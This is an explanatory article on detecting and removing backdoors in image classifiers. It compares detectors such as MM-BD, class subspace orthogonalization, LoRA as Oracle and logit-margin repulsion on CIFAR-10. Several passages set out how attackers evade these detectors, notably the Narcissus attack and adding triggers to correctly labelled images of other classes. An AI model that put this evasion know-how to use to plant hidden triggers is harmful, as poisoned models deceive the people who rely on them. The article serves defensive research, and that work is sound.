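Suppose 50 deer in a training set have yellow ear tags. Wildlife researchers may have tagged the animals, or an attacker may have pasted the tags into the photographs. If the images and labels are identical in both cases, any method that examines only the training set must give the same result for both. A network trained on the set will also learn the same link between yellow tags and deer in either case.

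The owner needs other information to tell the cases apart, such as a trusted collection of deer photographs or a record of where the images came from. Without it, the defence depends on an assumption about what attackers do. STRIP depends on the trigger outweighing the rest of the picture, Neural Cleanse depends on the trigger being smaller than any other shortcut to a class, and spectral signatures depend on the trigger moving the features of poisoned images away from those of clean ones.

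Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They define this assumption formally and derive a detection method that is guaranteed to work when it holds. To evade this method, an attacker would try to make the trigger weaker than some natural feature. The all-to-all results in FLARE suggest that this may be possible, though a feature that is slow to learn isn't necessarily weak.

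### Ignoring the features a class normally has

Some detectors search for an input that maximizes one class's score or its lead over the other classes. A backdoored class should reach an unusually high value because the trigger adds to its score, but a class with very distinctive natural features can reach one too.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis deal with this by suppressing each class's normal features during the search. They call the method class subspace orthogonalization, and illustrate it with a linear model. Suppose the weights for "bird" have a length of 6 and consist entirely of normal bird features. The weights for "deer" have a normal part of length 4 and, at right angles to it, a trigger part of length 3. For inputs of length 1, the highest possible score equals the length of the weights that the search can use:

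| Class | Ordinary search | Search without normal features |
|---|---|---|
| Bird (clean) | 6 | 0 |
| Deer (backdoored) | √(4² + 3²) = 5 | 3 |

The ordinary search makes "bird" look more suspicious. Once the search excludes normal features, only the backdoored class can still score above zero.

In a deep network, the method uses about ten clean images per class to estimate which features the network needs to recognise that class. It then penalises the search for producing similar features. Yang, Miller and Kesidis added this penalty to several detectors. The best results on CIFAR-10 came from MM-BD, which searches for the largest lead:

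| Model | MM-BD | MM-BD with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (share correctly cleared) | 86% | 96% |
| BadNets, 50 images (0.1%) | 82% | 92% |
| Label-consistent, 2,500 images (5%) | 30% | 76% |
| Narcissus, original settings | 16% | 56% |

The penalty helps most with clean-label attacks, but Narcissus still goes undetected in nearly half the trials. The benefit also depends on the underlying detector, since Neural Cleanse improved only from 0% to 4% on the label-consistent attack.

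The method assumes that the trigger's features differ from those of the target class. To test this, the researchers used pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog". Detection stayed at 90% or higher, even when the pieces were clearly visible.

Another attack in the same paper weakened detection more. The attacker relabels triggered images of one source class, but also adds the trigger to images of other classes and leaves their labels correct. The network learns to react to the trigger mainly on the source class. With 50 relabelled images (0.1%), detection fell from 96% to 70% when the attacker added 50 correctly labelled triggered images, and to 46% with 150. The attack's success rate fell only from 92% to 89%.

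### Which class did the attacker choose?

Knowing the target class makes a backdoor much easier to remove. *LoRA as Oracle* looks for it with a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be trained while the original weights W stay frozen. The adapter's update is the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. The method trains one adapter towards each class and measures two things:

E = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ (the relative size of the update)

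C = the cosine of the angle between ΔW and W

If the network already contains a shortcut to a class, the adapter should need only a small update in a direction that the weights favour. The suspicious class is therefore the one with a high C and a low E relative to the other classes.

With changed labels and 20% of the training set poisoned, the method picked the right class 86.7% of the time across four datasets. When 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set (500 images) was poisoned, its shortlist of suspect classes included the right one only 42% of the time. It also flagged a class in 42% of clean models with ten classes.

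Narcissus backdoors were even harder to detect. On four CIFAR-10 networks with a Narcissus backdoor, the adapter method and MM-BD each ranked the true class first in only one. Another detector, K-Arm, failed on all four, and Neural Cleanse failed on both networks where it was tried. The signal was too faint to use. On one of the adapter measures, the true class's deviation from the others scored 0.8 to 1.4, while a clean model produced a score of 2.08 by chance.

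The backdoor was not hard to remove once the method was given the class to repair. On ResNet-18, the attack's success rate fell from about 100% to 0.5%, and clean accuracy fell by four points. Repairing all ten classes instead lowered accuracy by 22 points. On VGG-19, repairing all ten classes lowered accuracy by 13 points and left the attack fully effective.

To get around this, *LoRA as Oracle* proposes repairing each class on a shortlist and keeping the repair that stops the attack. On ResNet-18, repairing the true target lowered the attack's success rate by 54 percentage points, while repairing the other three shortlisted classes had no effect. But measuring the success rate requires images with the real trigger, which the paper assumes the auditor doesn't have, so it is hard to see how an owner could run this test in practice.

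### Widening the gap between scores

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, a 2026 conference paper by Yang, Xu and colleagues, describes a defense that adjusts the model's scores directly. If a trigger works by raising the target class's score above all the others, the model's owner can lower that score on clean images until the trigger can no longer raise it enough.

The method first has to find the target class. It trains a copy of the network to get a small set of clean images wrong. This mostly disrupts the normal features and leaves the backdoor's features alone, so the backdoored class tends to end up with the highest average probability. For every clean image of another class, the method then adds the penalty

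max(0, z_c − z_best + m)

where z_c is the score of the suspected class, z_best is the highest score of any other class, and m is the gap the owner wants. Finally, it removes the features whose weights for the suspected class changed most and briefly retrains the network.

In the invented example, the clean truck leads by 5 points and the trigger shifts the difference by 9, so a gap of 10 would stop the flip. When Yang, Xu and colleagues used the penalty without the later steps, the attack's success rate also fell as the gap grew, from 70% with a gap of 1 to 43% with 2, 36% with 5 and 5% with 10.

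Using 1% of the data as clean examples, the full method lowered the average success rate of nine attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.8% to 0.5%, while accuracy fell by half a point. The repaired network made about as many mistakes on triggered images as on clean ones, so it had recovered the correct labels and not just stopped predicting the target class. The method also worked on backdoors that appear only after the owner compresses the model. In one case, removing half of a network's weights had raised the attack's success rate from 0.4% to almost 100%, and the repair lowered it to 1.5%.

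The nine attacks include the label-consistent attack and the 2019 sinusoid attack, which both use correct labels, but not Sleeper Agent or Narcissus. The researchers planted the backdoors in networks already trained on clean data, which may leave a different trace from training on poisoned data from the start. Their method found the right target class in every test. Because the repair depends on finding that class first, Narcissus is the obvious next test.
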